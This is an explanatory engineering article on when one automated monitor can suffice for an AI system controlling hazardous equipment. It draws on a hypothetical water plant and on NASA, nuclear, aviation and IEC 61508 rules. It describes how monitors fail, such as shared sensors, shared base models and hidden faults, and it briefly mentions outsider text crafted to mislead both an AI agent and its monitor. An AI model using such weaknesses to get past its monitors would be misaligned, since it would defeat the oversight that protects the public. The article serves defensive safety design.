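# When a single automated monitor is acceptable in a safety-critical AI system

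## What a sole automated monitor is and why it needs a justification

A safety monitor is a device or program that watches another system for dangerous behaviour and triggers a response when it detects any. Process plants, railways and aircraft have used monitors for decades, and companies now fit them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that control equipment or take other actions that could injure people. In some installations, the monitor's only backup is a person. Such a monitor is called a sole automated monitor because no other automatic check can detect dangerous behaviour by the AI system and trigger a response.

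Whether a single automated monitor is good enough depends on how often the AI system does something dangerous, how often the monitor misses it, and whether a person can still act in time.

### The water-plant example

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, an AI controller sets the chlorine dose at a drinking-water plant. Its designers expect it to command a dangerous dose once every two years on average. One monitor watches the controller and can force a fixed safe dose. If the monitor does nothing, an operator can shut off the dosing pump by hand. Overdosed water leaves the tank after 40 minutes, and nobody can recover it after that.

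Each dangerous command is a demand, an occasion when the AI system does something dangerous and the monitor has to act. A miss is a demand on which the monitor acts too late or not at all. About ten demands are likely at the plant over twenty years. The operator has to handle one of them if the monitor catches the other nine, but all ten if the monitor stops working before the first. The time available is the 40 minutes between the start of the dangerous condition and the point where harm can no longer be prevented.

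Both the monitor and the operator try to bring the plant to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard cannot develop further. Course slides in NC State's *Dependable Systems* (2025) use "fail stop" for a system that shuts down when a fault occurs, "fail safe" for one that moves to a safe mode and then stops, and "fail operate" for one that keeps working, possibly in a degraded mode. The slides describe fail-operate as much harder to provide. The fixed chlorine dose is a modest version of it, since water keeps flowing and stays disinfected, but with less precise dosing. Shutting off the pump is closer to fail-stop, and it ends disinfection along with the overdose. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on the hazard, and a stopped pump is a safe state for chlorine poisoning but a poor one for waterborne disease.

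The human backup consists of the documented people, cues, controls and procedures that the plant relies on when the monitor misses something. An experienced operator who has no alarm to react to, or who cannot reach the pump switch, is not a human backup.

### Redundancy and two ways of losing it

Redundancy is a second means of performing a function that can work when the first has failed. Designs sometimes include a second means that cannot do this. NASA's *Identification, Control, and Management of Critical Items Lists* (1995), a reliability guide, describes such a case in the Space Shuttle's redesigned solid rocket motor. Two nozzle joints had a primary and a secondary sealing surface and were ranked as having a backup. However, the specification required rework of any defect 3 thousandths of an inch deep on the primary surface, but allowed defects of up to 50 thousandths on the secondary.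 Analysts concluded that the joints should be ranked as having no backup against a failure that could cost lives.

Even a sound backup can fail together with the item it backs up. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two or more supposedly separate safeguards. NASA requires space systems that carry people to tolerate at least any single failure without catastrophe, and its notes say that redundancy alone does not meet the intent of the requirement. Two similar units can both fail in conditions that nobody anticipated. Units of different design resist this better if designers also keep them apart. If power for all of them runs through one conduit, a failure there can disable every unit. The same could happen at the water plant if the controller and the monitor both relied on one chlorine sensor. When that sensor reads low, the controller raises the dose, the monitor registers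 nothing wrong, and an operator who sees the same reading has no reason for alarm.

A hidden failure gives no sign until someone needs the failed item. Monitors are prone to hidden failures. Staff soon notice a monitor that trips for no reason, but one that can no longer trip looks the same as a working one until a demand occurs, meaning an event that should trip it. If demands arrive at random at an average of 0.5 a year, the probability of a year without one is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. A water-plant monitor that fails on 1 January therefore has a better than even chance of reaching the end of December without anyone noticing, unless somebody tests it.

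### Three arrangements that share a name

The UK's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has published a study that discusses AI monitoring at some length, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). Adelard, a safety consultancy that is part of NCC Group, wrote it under contract to ONR. The final version is dated 4 March 2026, with individual authors' names redacted. ONR's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page presents the study alongside a route map for regulating AI, and Adelard describes both as research reports. They are therefore a contractor's advice and do not bind nuclear site operators.

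Adelard sets out three claims that a developer might make for an AI component that will sometimes be wrong: that no wrong output leads to a hazard, that other parts of the system (automatic or human) prevent the hazard, or that the AI removes more serious risks than it brings. A sole automated monitor matters for the second claim, which would rest entirely on a person without it.

People use "AI monitoring" loosely, and it helps to separate three arrangements by asking where the poorly understood component sits.

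A simple check on an AI system is a conventional program or device that compares what the AI does with a limit. Adelard's examples include interlocks on valve positions in a cooling system, limits on a robot's range of movement, and geofencing, which uses location tracking to keep a vehicle inside a permitted area. Unlike the AI, such a check is predictable, so an engineer can list the ways it might fail and test for each. However, it does not detect dangerous behaviour that stays within the limits.

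When an AI model checks another AI system, both components are hard to predict. Designers use this arrangement when they cannot express the danger as a limit, for instance when a software agent could do damage through a series of steps that each look ordinary. Adelard accepts that some AI behaviour may be so complex that only another AI system can monitor it effectively, and suggests that the monitor could be simpler or more explainable. The monitor may still share blind spots with the system it checks.

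An AI system can also be the only monitor of a physical hazard, with no other AI involved. An example is a vision model that stops a machine when a person walks into its path, if the machine has no other guard. The hazard is familiar, and all the uncertainty is about the monitor. Here a demand comes from the machine or the person rather than from an AI system's mistake, but the other terms keep their meaning.

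The monitor for the water plant's AI controller could be either a conventional limit or a trained model. The arithmetic is the same for both, but supporting a claimed miss rate takes very different evidence for each.

### What a monitor watches

Adelard also sorts monitors by what they observe, into environment, health and behaviour monitors.

An environment monitor checks that the AI system's surroundings and inputs stay within the range its developers designed it for. This range is often called the operational design domain, especially for autonomous vehicles. Checking it can be simple, as when the input is a temperature, or close to impossible. Adelard gives the example of an object detector designed for certain lighting conditions, where deciding whether an image meets those conditions is much harder than comparing a number with a bound. One solution is to change the surroundings, e.g.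 by installing more lamps and measuring the light level. Inputs can also fall inside the specified range but differ from anything in the training data. A monitor for these has to learn from the same data as the AI system, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to catch them.

A health monitor checks the AI component's internal state for signs that it is uncertain or operating outside its effective region. One possible sign is the confidence value that many AI products supply. Adelard considers this value an approximation at best and says nobody should interpret it as a probability or base a reliability calculation on it. Nearly every health monitor is also either part of the AI component or dependent on its outputs. This creates a risk of common-cause failure, because whatever corrupts the output can also corrupt the confidence value.

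A behaviour monitor checks the AI component's outputs against bounds known to be safe. These bounds are hard to set. A chlorine feed rate that suits the water plant at full flow is an overdose when the flow drops, so one fixed ceiling on the feed rate will not catch every dangerous command. A very low ceiling would catch more of them, but it would also block many of the adjustments the plant bought the controller to make. Adelard describes the same trade-off for AI systems in general, saying that tight bounds make a system easier to monitor but give up part of the benefit of using AI.

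These categories overlap in practice. A geofence, for example, both limits what a vehicle does and keeps it in surroundings it can handle. At the water plant, an environment monitor might check the flow and cloudiness of the incoming water, and a health monitor might check the controller's confidence, but neither would check the dose. The monitor in the example is a behaviour monitor because it has to recognise a dangerous command.

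### Why the fallback is usually a person

Conventional safety engineering normally guards against a system's failure by providing another system that can take over. Adelard considers this unlikely to be possible for most AI components, because they perform tasks that people would otherwise assume need human intelligence. If ordinary software could work out the correct output for every input, engineers would have installed it instead. So when the monitor trips, there is probably no conventional system to take over, and control passes to the human responsible for watching.

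This argument is a persuasive explanation of why so many AI systems end up with one monitor and one person, but a weaker justification for having only one monitor, because it concerns the AI's full task and safety often requires much less. No ordinary program can match the water plant's controller, since the plant would otherwise use it, but a fixed dose requires no intelligence and keeps people safe for a while. Similarly, the operator only has to stop a pump, not work out the right dose.

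Checking an answer can also be easier than finding one. Adelard mentions applications in which only AI can search for good answers but conventional software can judge any given one, for example by modelling a design that an AI produced or by trying out a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin (a simulated copy of the plant). A second conventional check may well be feasible in those applications. A designer who claims that redundancy is impossible should say whether the function that cannot be duplicated is the AI's task, the detection of danger, or the move to a safe state.

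The argument is strongest for highly autonomous systems. Adelard doubts that anyone could list all the possible actions of a fully autonomous AI system, let alone determine which are safe. Monitoring then has to be reactive, meaning that it detects when the system has entered an unsafe state instead of preventing it from doing so. By the time a person learns of the problem, some of the time available to respond has passed.

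### NASA's rule for hazard-monitoring systems

NASA's engineers use failure modes and effects analysis to find all single failure points, which are items whose failure alone can lead to the harm in question. For each component, they list the ways it can fail and work out the worst effect of each failure. If an item's failure could cause loss of life, vehicle or mission, they record it on the critical items list with the reasons for accepting it.

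Read literally, this procedure can fail to classify a monitor as a critical item even when it is the last automatic barrier between an AI controller and the public. Suppose an analyst at the water plant assumes that the monitor has failed and everything else is working. The controller still commands a sensible dose and the water is fine, so the monitor's failure does no harm. Harm would require a second, unrelated failure, and the ground rules of NASA's method leave combinations of unrelated failures to a separate hazard analysis.

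NASA's *Identification, Control, and Management of GSE Critical Items* (1996) closes this gap for ground support equipment (GSE), the cranes, platforms and other gear that served the Space Shuttle on the ground. For a single failure point in a safety or hazard-monitoring system, the analyst must assume that the hazardous condition "has already occurred". This changes the result for the water plant. A dangerous dose is entering the tank, the monitor is silent, and overdosed water will leave in 40 minutes unless the operator stops the pump, so the monitor is a critical item. It remains one despite the operator, because NASA decides whether a function is critical without regard to available redundancy. The operator's action, and the time it takes, belong in the argument for accepting the risk.

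The rule also covers monitors that consist only of code. The guide includes software elements among the components to analyze, and NASA elsewhere defines software safety to cover both software that contributes to a hazard and software that helps mitigate or control it.

NASA can keep a single failure point that is on the list, but its general policy is to do so only when special conditions, such as technology, operations or cost, prevent engineers from designing it out. Keeping one requires a retention rationale, a written justification that draws on design, testing, inspection, failure history and operational use. For Shuttle ground equipment, it also required a waiver, which is formal permission to depart from a requirement, given by someone with the authority to do so. The requirement was called "fail safe", and it meant that equipment had to sustain a failure without loss of vehicle systems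 or of personnel capability. The NC State slides use the term in a different sense. Engineers first tried to design out single failure points, and sometimes they succeeded. For a 325-ton bridge crane in the Vehicle Assembly Building at Kennedy Space Center, engineers ran the analysis alongside the design work and finished with no single failure points.

The rule ignores probability, so a monitor for an event that nobody expects in the plant's lifetime goes on the list just like a monitor that acts every month. An item's place on the list means only that somebody has to justify it, and the justification can take account of how rare the event is. Ignoring probability also matters less for AI systems. The designers of the chlorine controller already expect a dangerous command every two years, so an analyst who assumes that the hazard has occurred is assuming an ordinary event.

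The evidence NASA requires is harder to carry over to AI systems than the rule itself. NASA's method relies on an analyst being able to list a component's failure modes and identify a design feature, test or inspection that deals with each. That is feasible for a crane gear or a limit switch, but nobody has a complete list of failure modes for a trained model. If the monitor is itself a trained model, the justification has to rely much more on measured performance.

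## Finding out whether the monitor is the only check

A design document may list more safeguards than the system has, because two entries may depend on the same part and another may never have worked. Engineers can check by applying failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the method behind NASA's critical items list, to each of the monitor's functions and then examining what every claimed backup depends on.

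Finding out whether the monitor is the only check is cheaper before anyone builds the system. *Space Vehicle Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide* (Duphily, 2009) reports that US national space programs were discovering single-point failures during final testing or in orbit because developers were not using FMECA effectively.

### Analysing the monitor's functions

NASA's *Standard for Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, an undated draft from the Goddard Space Flight Center, starts with a block diagram that shows the inputs and outputs of each function. For a monitor, the analysis then goes as follows:

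1. List everything the monitor has to do.
2. Assume that one function fails, and go through the ways it could fail.
3. Trace the worst effect without counting any redundancy. The hazard is already present, as in NASA's rule for hazard-monitoring systems.
4. Ask which remaining safeguards would still work after this particular failure.

An analyst can start looking for ways a program could fail with a list by the U.S. Department of Defense (2023). It includes software that does not execute a function, executes it at the wrong time or in the wrong state, or cannot detect its own faults.

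Here is part of the analysis for the plant, again with invented details:

| Function | Assumed failure | Worst effect, no redundancy counted | What might still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the dose | The value freezes at a normal level | Overdosed water reaches the public | The operator, if the control-room display has a different source |
| Judge whether the dose is dangerous | The limit is too high | Overdosed water reaches the public | The operator, if the operating procedure gives a correct limit |
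| Switch the pump to the fixed dose | The switch sticks | Overdosed water reaches the public | The operator, if the hand control bypasses that switch |
| Leave safe doses alone | The monitor trips for no reason | Less precise dosing | The operator can restore normal control |

The useful part of the last column is the "if", which someone has to check by inspecting where the display gets its reading and how the hand control is wired.

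Analysts tend to leave protective devices out of failure analyses. As part of an independent reassessment that McDonnell Douglas began after the Challenger accident, Traves (1986), in *Independent Orbiter Assessment FMEA/CIL Instructions and Ground Rules*, found that the Space Shuttle's analyses did not consider a fuse or circuit breaker that fails to cut the current. An analyst could omit that failure by the same reasoning that would excuse the water plant's monitor. Traves recommended assuming that the fault exists and the device has to work, as NASA's rule requires for hazard monitors.

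Another gap is that NASA's draft standard assumes all inputs to the item under analysis are within specification. An engineer who follows it will not consider on the monitor's worksheet what happens when the chlorine sensor reads low. That failure belongs on the sensor's worksheet, and recording it there helps only if the worksheet also lists everything that uses the reading. A later Goddard handbook, *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024), similarly records a bad signal as a failure mode at its source, and it has a separate table for common causes.

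Engineers also need to decide where one item ends and the next begins. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), a guide for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides a system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures, including software errors, can credibly be expected not to spread to other equipment. Circuit cards that share a connecting board and a power supply count as one block. Preckshot considers it difficult to defend a claim that two programs on one computer are separate if the claim depends on the reliability of the operating system that keeps them apart. Even separate computers can disturb each other over a network. By this standard, an AI controller and a monitor that run on the same server are one block. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended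 Best Practices* (2024) lists definitions of "fault containment regions", a similar idea, among the evidence NASA needs at design reviews.

### NASA's criticality categories

The analyst then categorizes each failure by its worst effect. In NASA's draft standard, Category 1 covers failures that could cause serious injury, loss of life or loss of the launch vehicle. Category 2 covers the loss of one or more mission objectives, and Categories 3 and 4 cover lesser effects. The letter R marks redundant items. An item is 1R if it belongs to a set of identical or equivalent items that could have Category 1 effects if all of them failed. Monitors have their own category, 1S, which covers failures in a safety or hazard-monitoring system that could let a hazard lead to Category 1 effects.

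The water plant's monitor would be a 1S item by analogy. But labels differ between documents, and an engineer who searches for the wrong label can miss a monitor. Lindsey classifies failures that could prevent the detection of a catastrophic hazard as type 2S, with a severity of 4 out of 5. Type 2S failures make an item critical, but Lindsey's definition of a single point failure covers only types 1 and 1SC. Such a monitor therefore goes on the critical items list, not the list of single point failures.

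Shuttle analysts gave each item two ratings: functional criticality, which ignored redundancy, and hardware criticality, which took it into account. An item could therefore be rated 1R/3, meaning that its function was essential to life but the hardware itself was nonessential. A 1R/3 item that passed three tests, called redundancy screens, dropped off the critical items list automatically. Nobody then had to write a retention rationale for it, and senior program managers had no direct sight of it. Traves found the double rating confusing, objected to these consequences, and recommended that items leave the list only with those managers' approval.

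### The three redundancy screens

The screens come from instructions that Rockwell International, which built the Shuttle orbiter, issued in January 1984, and NASA's own instructions of September 1986 kept them. Their wording is easy to misread. In the instructions, as quoted in the appendices to Traves, all three screens describe ways for an item to fail:

- Staff cannot check the redundant elements during the normal turnaround between missions.
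- The flight crew cannot readily detect the loss of a redundant element.
- A single credible cause or event, such as contamination or explosion, can remove all the redundant elements.

Traves's main text turns the checkout and detection screens into conditions for passing, but leaves the single-cause screen as a condition for failing. A reader who takes all three as conditions for passing would get the single-cause screen backwards.

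Traves objected to each screen. An item passed the checkout screen if it was "capable of checkout", even though a procedure might omit the check or a later revision might delete it. Traves wanted the screen to require that staff actually check the redundant elements. The same objection applies to an AI monitor with a built-in test mode that no one runs.

Rockwell's instructions did not define "readily detectable" for the detection screen. Traves proposed that an alert or display must prompt a crew member to respond, and that a warning from the ground should count only if it leaves enough time to act. NASA's instructions exempted standby equipment, in which only one path operates at a time. Traves wanted standby equipment to fail the screen unless the crew tested it regularly in flight, since its failures would otherwise stay hidden. Failures in AI monitors can also stay hidden. Many of these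 monitors send a regular signal to show that they are running, but a monitor whose limit is wrong or whose input has frozen can keep sending it.

Both sets of instructions also told analysts not to consider fire in the single-cause screen. When Traves objected, the nuclear industry had known for eleven years that a fire could disable redundant equipment. Traves argued that fire is as credible a cause as contamination or explosion, and proposed an additional screen for items that could start or feed a fire.

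### Browns Ferry: separate pumps, neighbouring cables

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The foam sealing the gap caught fire. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those for redundant safety equipment. The Unit 1 reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Operators used pumps outside those systems to keep the fuel covered with water, and the fuel was not damaged.

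A diagram of the plant's cooling functions would have shown several ways to cool the reactor, but a map of the cable routes would have shown that one fire could disable many of them. Traves later raised the same problem for the Shuttle, where Rockwell reviewed selected schematics to check that redundant functions were separated. A schematic may not show how close two parts are, so Traves recommended as-built drawings and mock-ups.

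US fire rules for older reactors now specify what counts as separation. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* describes three acceptable arrangements for redundant shutdown equipment in the same fire area outside the containment. The plant can put a three-hour fire barrier between the two sets, use a one-hour barrier with fire detectors and automatic suppression, or keep the sets more than 6.1 metres apart with nothing combustible in between, also with detectors and automatic suppression. An inspector can check the separation by measuring the distance or looking up the barrier's rating.

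### What AI safeguards can share

Dependencies between AI safeguards are harder to see than those in older equipment. *RIL-1101*, a document on digital instrumentation and control systems in nuclear plants, notes that a reviewer of older equipment can readily see the connections as wires and pipes. Two software products can use the same model without any visible connection between them.

Buying from two suppliers does not show that the checks are independent either. Preckshot points out that different computers often use the same chips, and that two suppliers may even relabel and sell the same circuit board. Preckshot also cites evidence, though sparse, that different programmers working from the same requirements make similar mistakes too often. AI suppliers can likewise build on the same base model, a large general-purpose model adapted for particular products.

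The checklist below applies this reasoning to AI safeguards. The entries on models, training data and prompts have no equivalent in Preckshot's guide.

| Shared item | How it could defeat both safeguards | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One wrong reading makes a dangerous state look normal | Does each safeguard have its own sensor, preferably for a different quantity? |
| Input data | A processing step delays, drops or rescales a value before both receive it | Where do the two data paths separate, and can the AI system alter the data? |
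| Base model | Both products misjudge the same unusual case | Which model and version does each supplier use? |
| Training data | The data omit or mislabel a type of danger, so neither model learns it | Do the datasets or the people who label them overlap? |
| Prompt | The same written instructions give both models the same faulty definition of danger | Who wrote each prompt, and can text from outsiders reach both models? |
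| Cloud provider | One outage or suspended account stops both | What does each safeguard do when staff disconnect the network? |
| Power | One breaker or supply shuts both down | Which circuit feeds each safeguard, including its sensors and switches? |
| Software update | One faulty release changes both on the same day | Can staff update one and leave the other alone until they have tested the new version? |
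| Person who sets the thresholds | One misunderstanding puts both limits in the wrong place | Did a second person work out the other limit independently? |

Preckshot gives an example similar to the last entry. If one technician calibrates every redundant instrument, one systematic error can affect them all, so having different people calibrate them gives some protection.

A shared component disqualifies a backup only if the hazard remains when that component fails. If the water plant's dosing pump stops whenever the power fails, two monitors can share a power supply, because a power cut cannot cause an overdose. A shared cloud provider is a problem because an outage could disable both monitors while the pump keeps running. Two monitors built on the same base model may still disagree on many cases, and the only way to find out how often they miss the same ones is to measure it.

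### Two checks and one chlorine sensor

Suppose the water plant's owner claims to have two automatic checks. Check A forces the fixed dose when the chlorine reading exceeds 4 milligrams per litre (mg/L). Check B is a trained model from another supplier, which compares the controller's commands with the chlorine reading and forces the fixed dose if a command looks wrong. The two checks have different designs, run on different computers and use separate power supplies, but they both read the same chlorine sensor.

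The controller's target is 1 mg/L. One night, dirt builds up on the sensor and its reading sticks at 0.5 mg/L. The controller raises the dose, but the reading doesn't change, so it keeps raising the dose until the water contains 8 mg/L. Check A compares 0.5 with its limit of 4 and does nothing. Check B also does nothing, because a good controller should raise the dose when the reading is low. The operator's screen also shows 0.5.

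The owner cannot count these checks as two independent safeguards, because one sensor failure defeats both. They count as one on the critical items list, and the shared sensor needs a separate entry. On this night they gave no protection, because the sensor fault that caused the overdose also kept both checks from detecting it. Check B does add some protection against other failures. If the sensor is working and a programming error makes the controller command a wildly wrong dose, B might catch a case that A misses. The owner therefore has to specify which failures the redundancy covers.

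A better second check would measure something else, which Preckshot calls signal diversity. The plant could divide the rate at which the pump feeds chlorine by the flow of water:

dose (mg/L) = chlorine feed (grams per hour) ÷ water flow (cubic metres per hour)

On the night in question, the pump is feeding 2,000 grams an hour into a flow of 250 cubic metres an hour. That is 8 mg/L, so the new check trips without using the chlorine sensor. It also avoids the problem of a fixed ceiling on the feed rate. Its weakness is that a flow meter that reads too high would make a dangerous dose look normal, but the chlorine sensor would still show that overdose, so Check A could catch it. Unless the owner installs something like this, the plant has no second check that can do the first one's job if it fails.

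### Therac-25: the interlocks that disappeared

A manufacturer can also remove redundancy when it updates a product. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevented the beam from operating in a dangerous configuration. AECL replaced many of these with software in the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal.

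The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger electron beam, with a metal target between the beam and the patient. In two of the accidents, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. If the operator finished the correction within about eight seconds, the software could leave the strong beam on with no target in its path.

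The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam, so users saw blown fuses instead of overdoses. Nobody recorded how often the interlocks had prevented an overdose, so the software looked more trustworthy than it was. In the Therac-25, the same computer set up the treatment and checked that the setup was safe, so a single software mistake could make both fail.

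An analysis of functions would still have listed "control the beam" and "prevent an unsafe beam" separately. Engineers need to check what carries out each function, and check again whenever a new version replaces hardware with software. Similarly, a supplier could move the water plant's monitor into the controller's software to save the cost of a separate box, and the plant's documents might still list a controller and a monitor.

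### Why engineers also need fault trees

FMEA starts with one failed part and traces its effects upwards. The Shuttle ground-equipment analysis did consider two redundant items failing together, but NASA left human error and combinations of unrelated failures to hazard analysis. Suppose a technician at the water plant disconnects the monitor for calibration and forgets to reconnect it. A month later, the controller commands an overdose while the only operator is at another site. None of these events does harm alone, and two of them are human actions rather than equipment failures.

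Some versions of the method cover more, such as the process analysis Lindsey describes, which examines each step of a procedure, including human mistakes. But the handbook's ground rules exclude sabotage and misuse. That is a serious omission for an AI agent that reads text from outsiders, because someone may write that text to mislead both the agent and its monitor. The hazard analysis has to cover such attacks.

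Hazard analysis works downwards from the harm. Engineers commonly draw it as a fault tree, which joins events with "and" where all of them are necessary and with "or" where any one is enough. For the water plant with Checks A and B, let *c* be a controller error, *a* and *b* separate failures of the two checks, *h* a mistake by the operator, and *s* a chlorine sensor that reads low. The low reading can cause the overdose, blind either check and mislead the operator, so it appears in every bracket:

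overdose reaches the public = (*c* or *s*) and (*a* or *s*) and (*b* or *s*) and (*h* or *s*)

By the ordinary rules of logic, this simplifies to:

*s* or (*c* and *a* and *b* and *h*)

The long combination looks reassuring, since it needs four separate failures. The lone *s* shows that the sensor can cause the accident by itself. Adding a third or a tenth check that reads the same sensor would lengthen the combination and leave the *s* untouched. If the owner replaces Check B with the flow-based check, the low reading no longer affects *b*, and the result becomes:

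(*s* and *b*) or (*c* and *a* and *b* and *h*)

A bad chlorine sensor can now cause harm only if the flow-based check also fails. The same fault tree can include human error. If one technician uses a faulty procedure to calibrate both the chlorine sensor and the flow meter, that mistake is another event that can defeat both checks.

A fault tree combines only the events someone has put into it. Leveson and Turner report that AECL drew one for the Therac-25 in 1983 but left out software errors. AECL put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. An engineer would repeat this mistake if the water plant's tree included failures of the monitor's power supply, wiring and computer, but not the case where its trained model runs normally and judges a dangerous dose to be safe.

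## When sector rules forbid, limit or allow a single check

Aviation and nuclear regulators, NASA and engineering standards bodies all have rules about relying on a single safeguard. The rules differ mainly in what determines whether one is enough. For large aircraft it is the severity of the outcome, and in several industrial standards it is how many of the safeguard's own failures would be detected before it is needed. Most of these rules predate AI monitors, so applying them to a trained model takes some interpretation. The water-plant calculations below illustrate how the rules work and do not describe drinking-water law.

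### Large aircraft: how bad the outcome would be

Section 25.1309 of the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) airworthiness standards is the agency's main safety rule for large aircraft. It sorts failure conditions by severity and limits the probability of each. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024, revised the section.

A catastrophic condition would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. It must not result from a single failure, and it must be extremely improbable, which means that nobody expects it to occur during the entire operational life of all airplanes of the type. A hazardous condition, the next most severe category, can seriously injure or kill a relatively small number of people other than the flight crew. It must be extremely remote, but section 25.1309 does not separately forbid a single failure from causing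 it. The FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B sets these probabilities at roughly one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic conditions and one in ten million for hazardous ones.

A manufacturer can therefore rely on a single device whose failure might kill one passenger, if that failure is rare enough, but not on one whose failure could bring down the airplane, however rare that failure is. The FAA exempts a few failures from this section and covers them in other rules. One example is an engine rotor bursting through its casing, since no backup rotor can be fitted to take over.

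An accident that requires both a mistake by an AI controller and a failed monitor involves two failures, so the ban on single failures does not settle the matter. The earlier rules allowed the FAA to certify an airplane in which a hidden failure could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. For a catastrophe that results from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer now has to show that:

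- adding more fault tolerance is impractical;
- with one hidden failure already present, the remaining probability of catastrophe is remote, so nobody expects it to happen to each airplane during its life;
- the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The water plant would fail the second test. If its monitor failed unnoticed, the next dangerous command would cause an overdose unless the operator stepped in, and the designers expect ten such commands in twenty years. A more reliable monitor would not help, because the test assumes the monitor has already failed. The plant would need another barrier or a controller that issues far fewer dangerous commands.

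### Nuclear plants: what kind of failure it is

In U.S. nuclear regulations, General Design Criterion 21 requires the systems that shut down and protect a reactor to have enough redundancy that no single failure causes the loss of the protection function. Engineers call this the single-failure criterion. It applies even if a plant argues that the failure is unlikely.

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2020), a draft of an earlier edition of the NRC's guidance on digital systems, uses "single failure" to cover the cascading effects of one random hardware failure, faults that spread through connections, and faults in shared resources. By this definition, the stuck chlorine sensor that blinded both of the water plant's checks would count as one failure. The NRC expects such failures during a nuclear plant's life and requires designers to analyse them with conservative assumptions.

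If four redundant channels run the same program, one hidden programming error can disable all four at once. Traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely this is, so the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), Revision 9 of the same document, treats it as an event beyond those the plant must be designed to withstand. Applicants must still address it, but they have several ways to do so and may use realistic assumptions instead of conservative ones.

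They can try to rule the defect out by building the system from portions that work differently and share no critical resources, or by testing it exhaustively. The NRC defines exhaustive testing as covering every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every logic path and every transition between modes. A device with ten on/off inputs has 1,024 input combinations, which is manageable before sequences are considered. But a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100, or about 10^30, so no one could test a vision-based monitor this way.

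Applicants can also provide a different way to perform the same function, or to perform another function that deals with the problem. It can be automatic or manual. The equipment does not have to be safety-grade, but it must be good enough to work reliably in the conditions of the event. Manual action counts only if the applicant has shown that it is feasible and reliable in the time available.

Otherwise, applicants can show that the consequences would be acceptable or that the defect adds very little risk. For events expected during a plant's life, acceptable consequences include a radiation release of no more than 10% of the applicable dose guideline. A defect is not "risk significant" if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release of radiation by less than one in ten million per year. The application must also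 satisfy the NRC's wider principles for decisions based on risk, such as keeping adequate safety margins.

The NRC's commissioners approved this last option in May 2023, after their staff asked for a policy that could allow a plant to omit a diverse automatic system. A U.S. reactor may now be able to rely on one automatic design with operators as backup, but it still needs redundant channels within that design. The NRC also expects independent displays and manual controls in the main control room for the most important safety functions, unless the applicant can show that another approach is equally safe. The document is guidance for NRC reviewers, so applicants can propose alternatives.

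### NASA: whether engineers can remove it

NASA bans single failure points by default but allows exceptions for technical, operational or cost reasons, sometimes with a waiver. NASA found that probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how likely different accidents are, can strengthen the case for keeping a single failure point if they show that the risk is acceptably low.

NASA has since given projects more freedom over their methods. Its reliability standard for spaceflight systems (NASA, 2017) sets objectives and generally avoids prescribing processes. Each project has to justify how far it will pursue each objective, in proportion to the risk it has accepted. Once the stakeholders and NASA's technical authority for safety agree to the plan, the project has to follow it. The standard defines risk acceptance as formally justifying and documenting a decision not to mitigate a risk.

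The FAA's rule has no cost exception for a single failure that would destroy an airliner. This difference may be partly because NASA owns the mission and can explain the risk to the crew, whereas airline passengers cannot inspect the design or negotiate over it. The water plant's customers are in the same position as the passengers, so its owner would have difficulty defending a single monitor with NASA's cost argument alone.

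### IEC 61508: how many failures are safe or detected

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, permits a single channel but sets stricter requirements for it than for redundant channels. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 means failing fewer than 1 in 10 times it is needed, SIL 2 means fewer than 1 in 100, and each further level up to SIL 4 lowers the limit tenfold.

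Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults a system can suffer and still perform its function. A single channel has a tolerance of zero. The standard then limits the SIL that the channel can claim according to its safe failure fraction:

safe failure fraction = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) ÷ (all safe and dangerous failures)

A safe failure pushes the system towards its safe state, as when a monitor trips for no reason. A detected dangerous failure stops the monitor from working, but its self-tests find the fault. The limits for complex parts, which include microprocessors, are:

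| Safe failure fraction | Highest level with one channel | Highest level if the system tolerates one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

The limits are looser for simple parts with well-understood failure modes, and the standard has an alternative route for equipment with good reliability data from the field.

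Suppose the water plant's single-channel monitor has 1.0 safe failures, 0.6 detected dangerous failures and 0.4 undetected dangerous failures per million hours. Its safe failure fraction is (1.0 + 0.6) ÷ 2.0, or 80%, so it qualifies for SIL 1 at most.

If staff test the monitor fully once a year, a hidden failure lasts half a year on average before they find it. The average probability that the monitor has failed when needed is therefore about 0.4 × 10^(−6) × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 1 in 570. That would be good enough for SIL 2, but the standard still limits this single channel to SIL 1. The owner could reach SIL 2 by adding a second channel, or by improving the self-tests until they find half of the remaining hidden failures, which would raise the fraction to 1.8 ÷ 2.0, or 90%.

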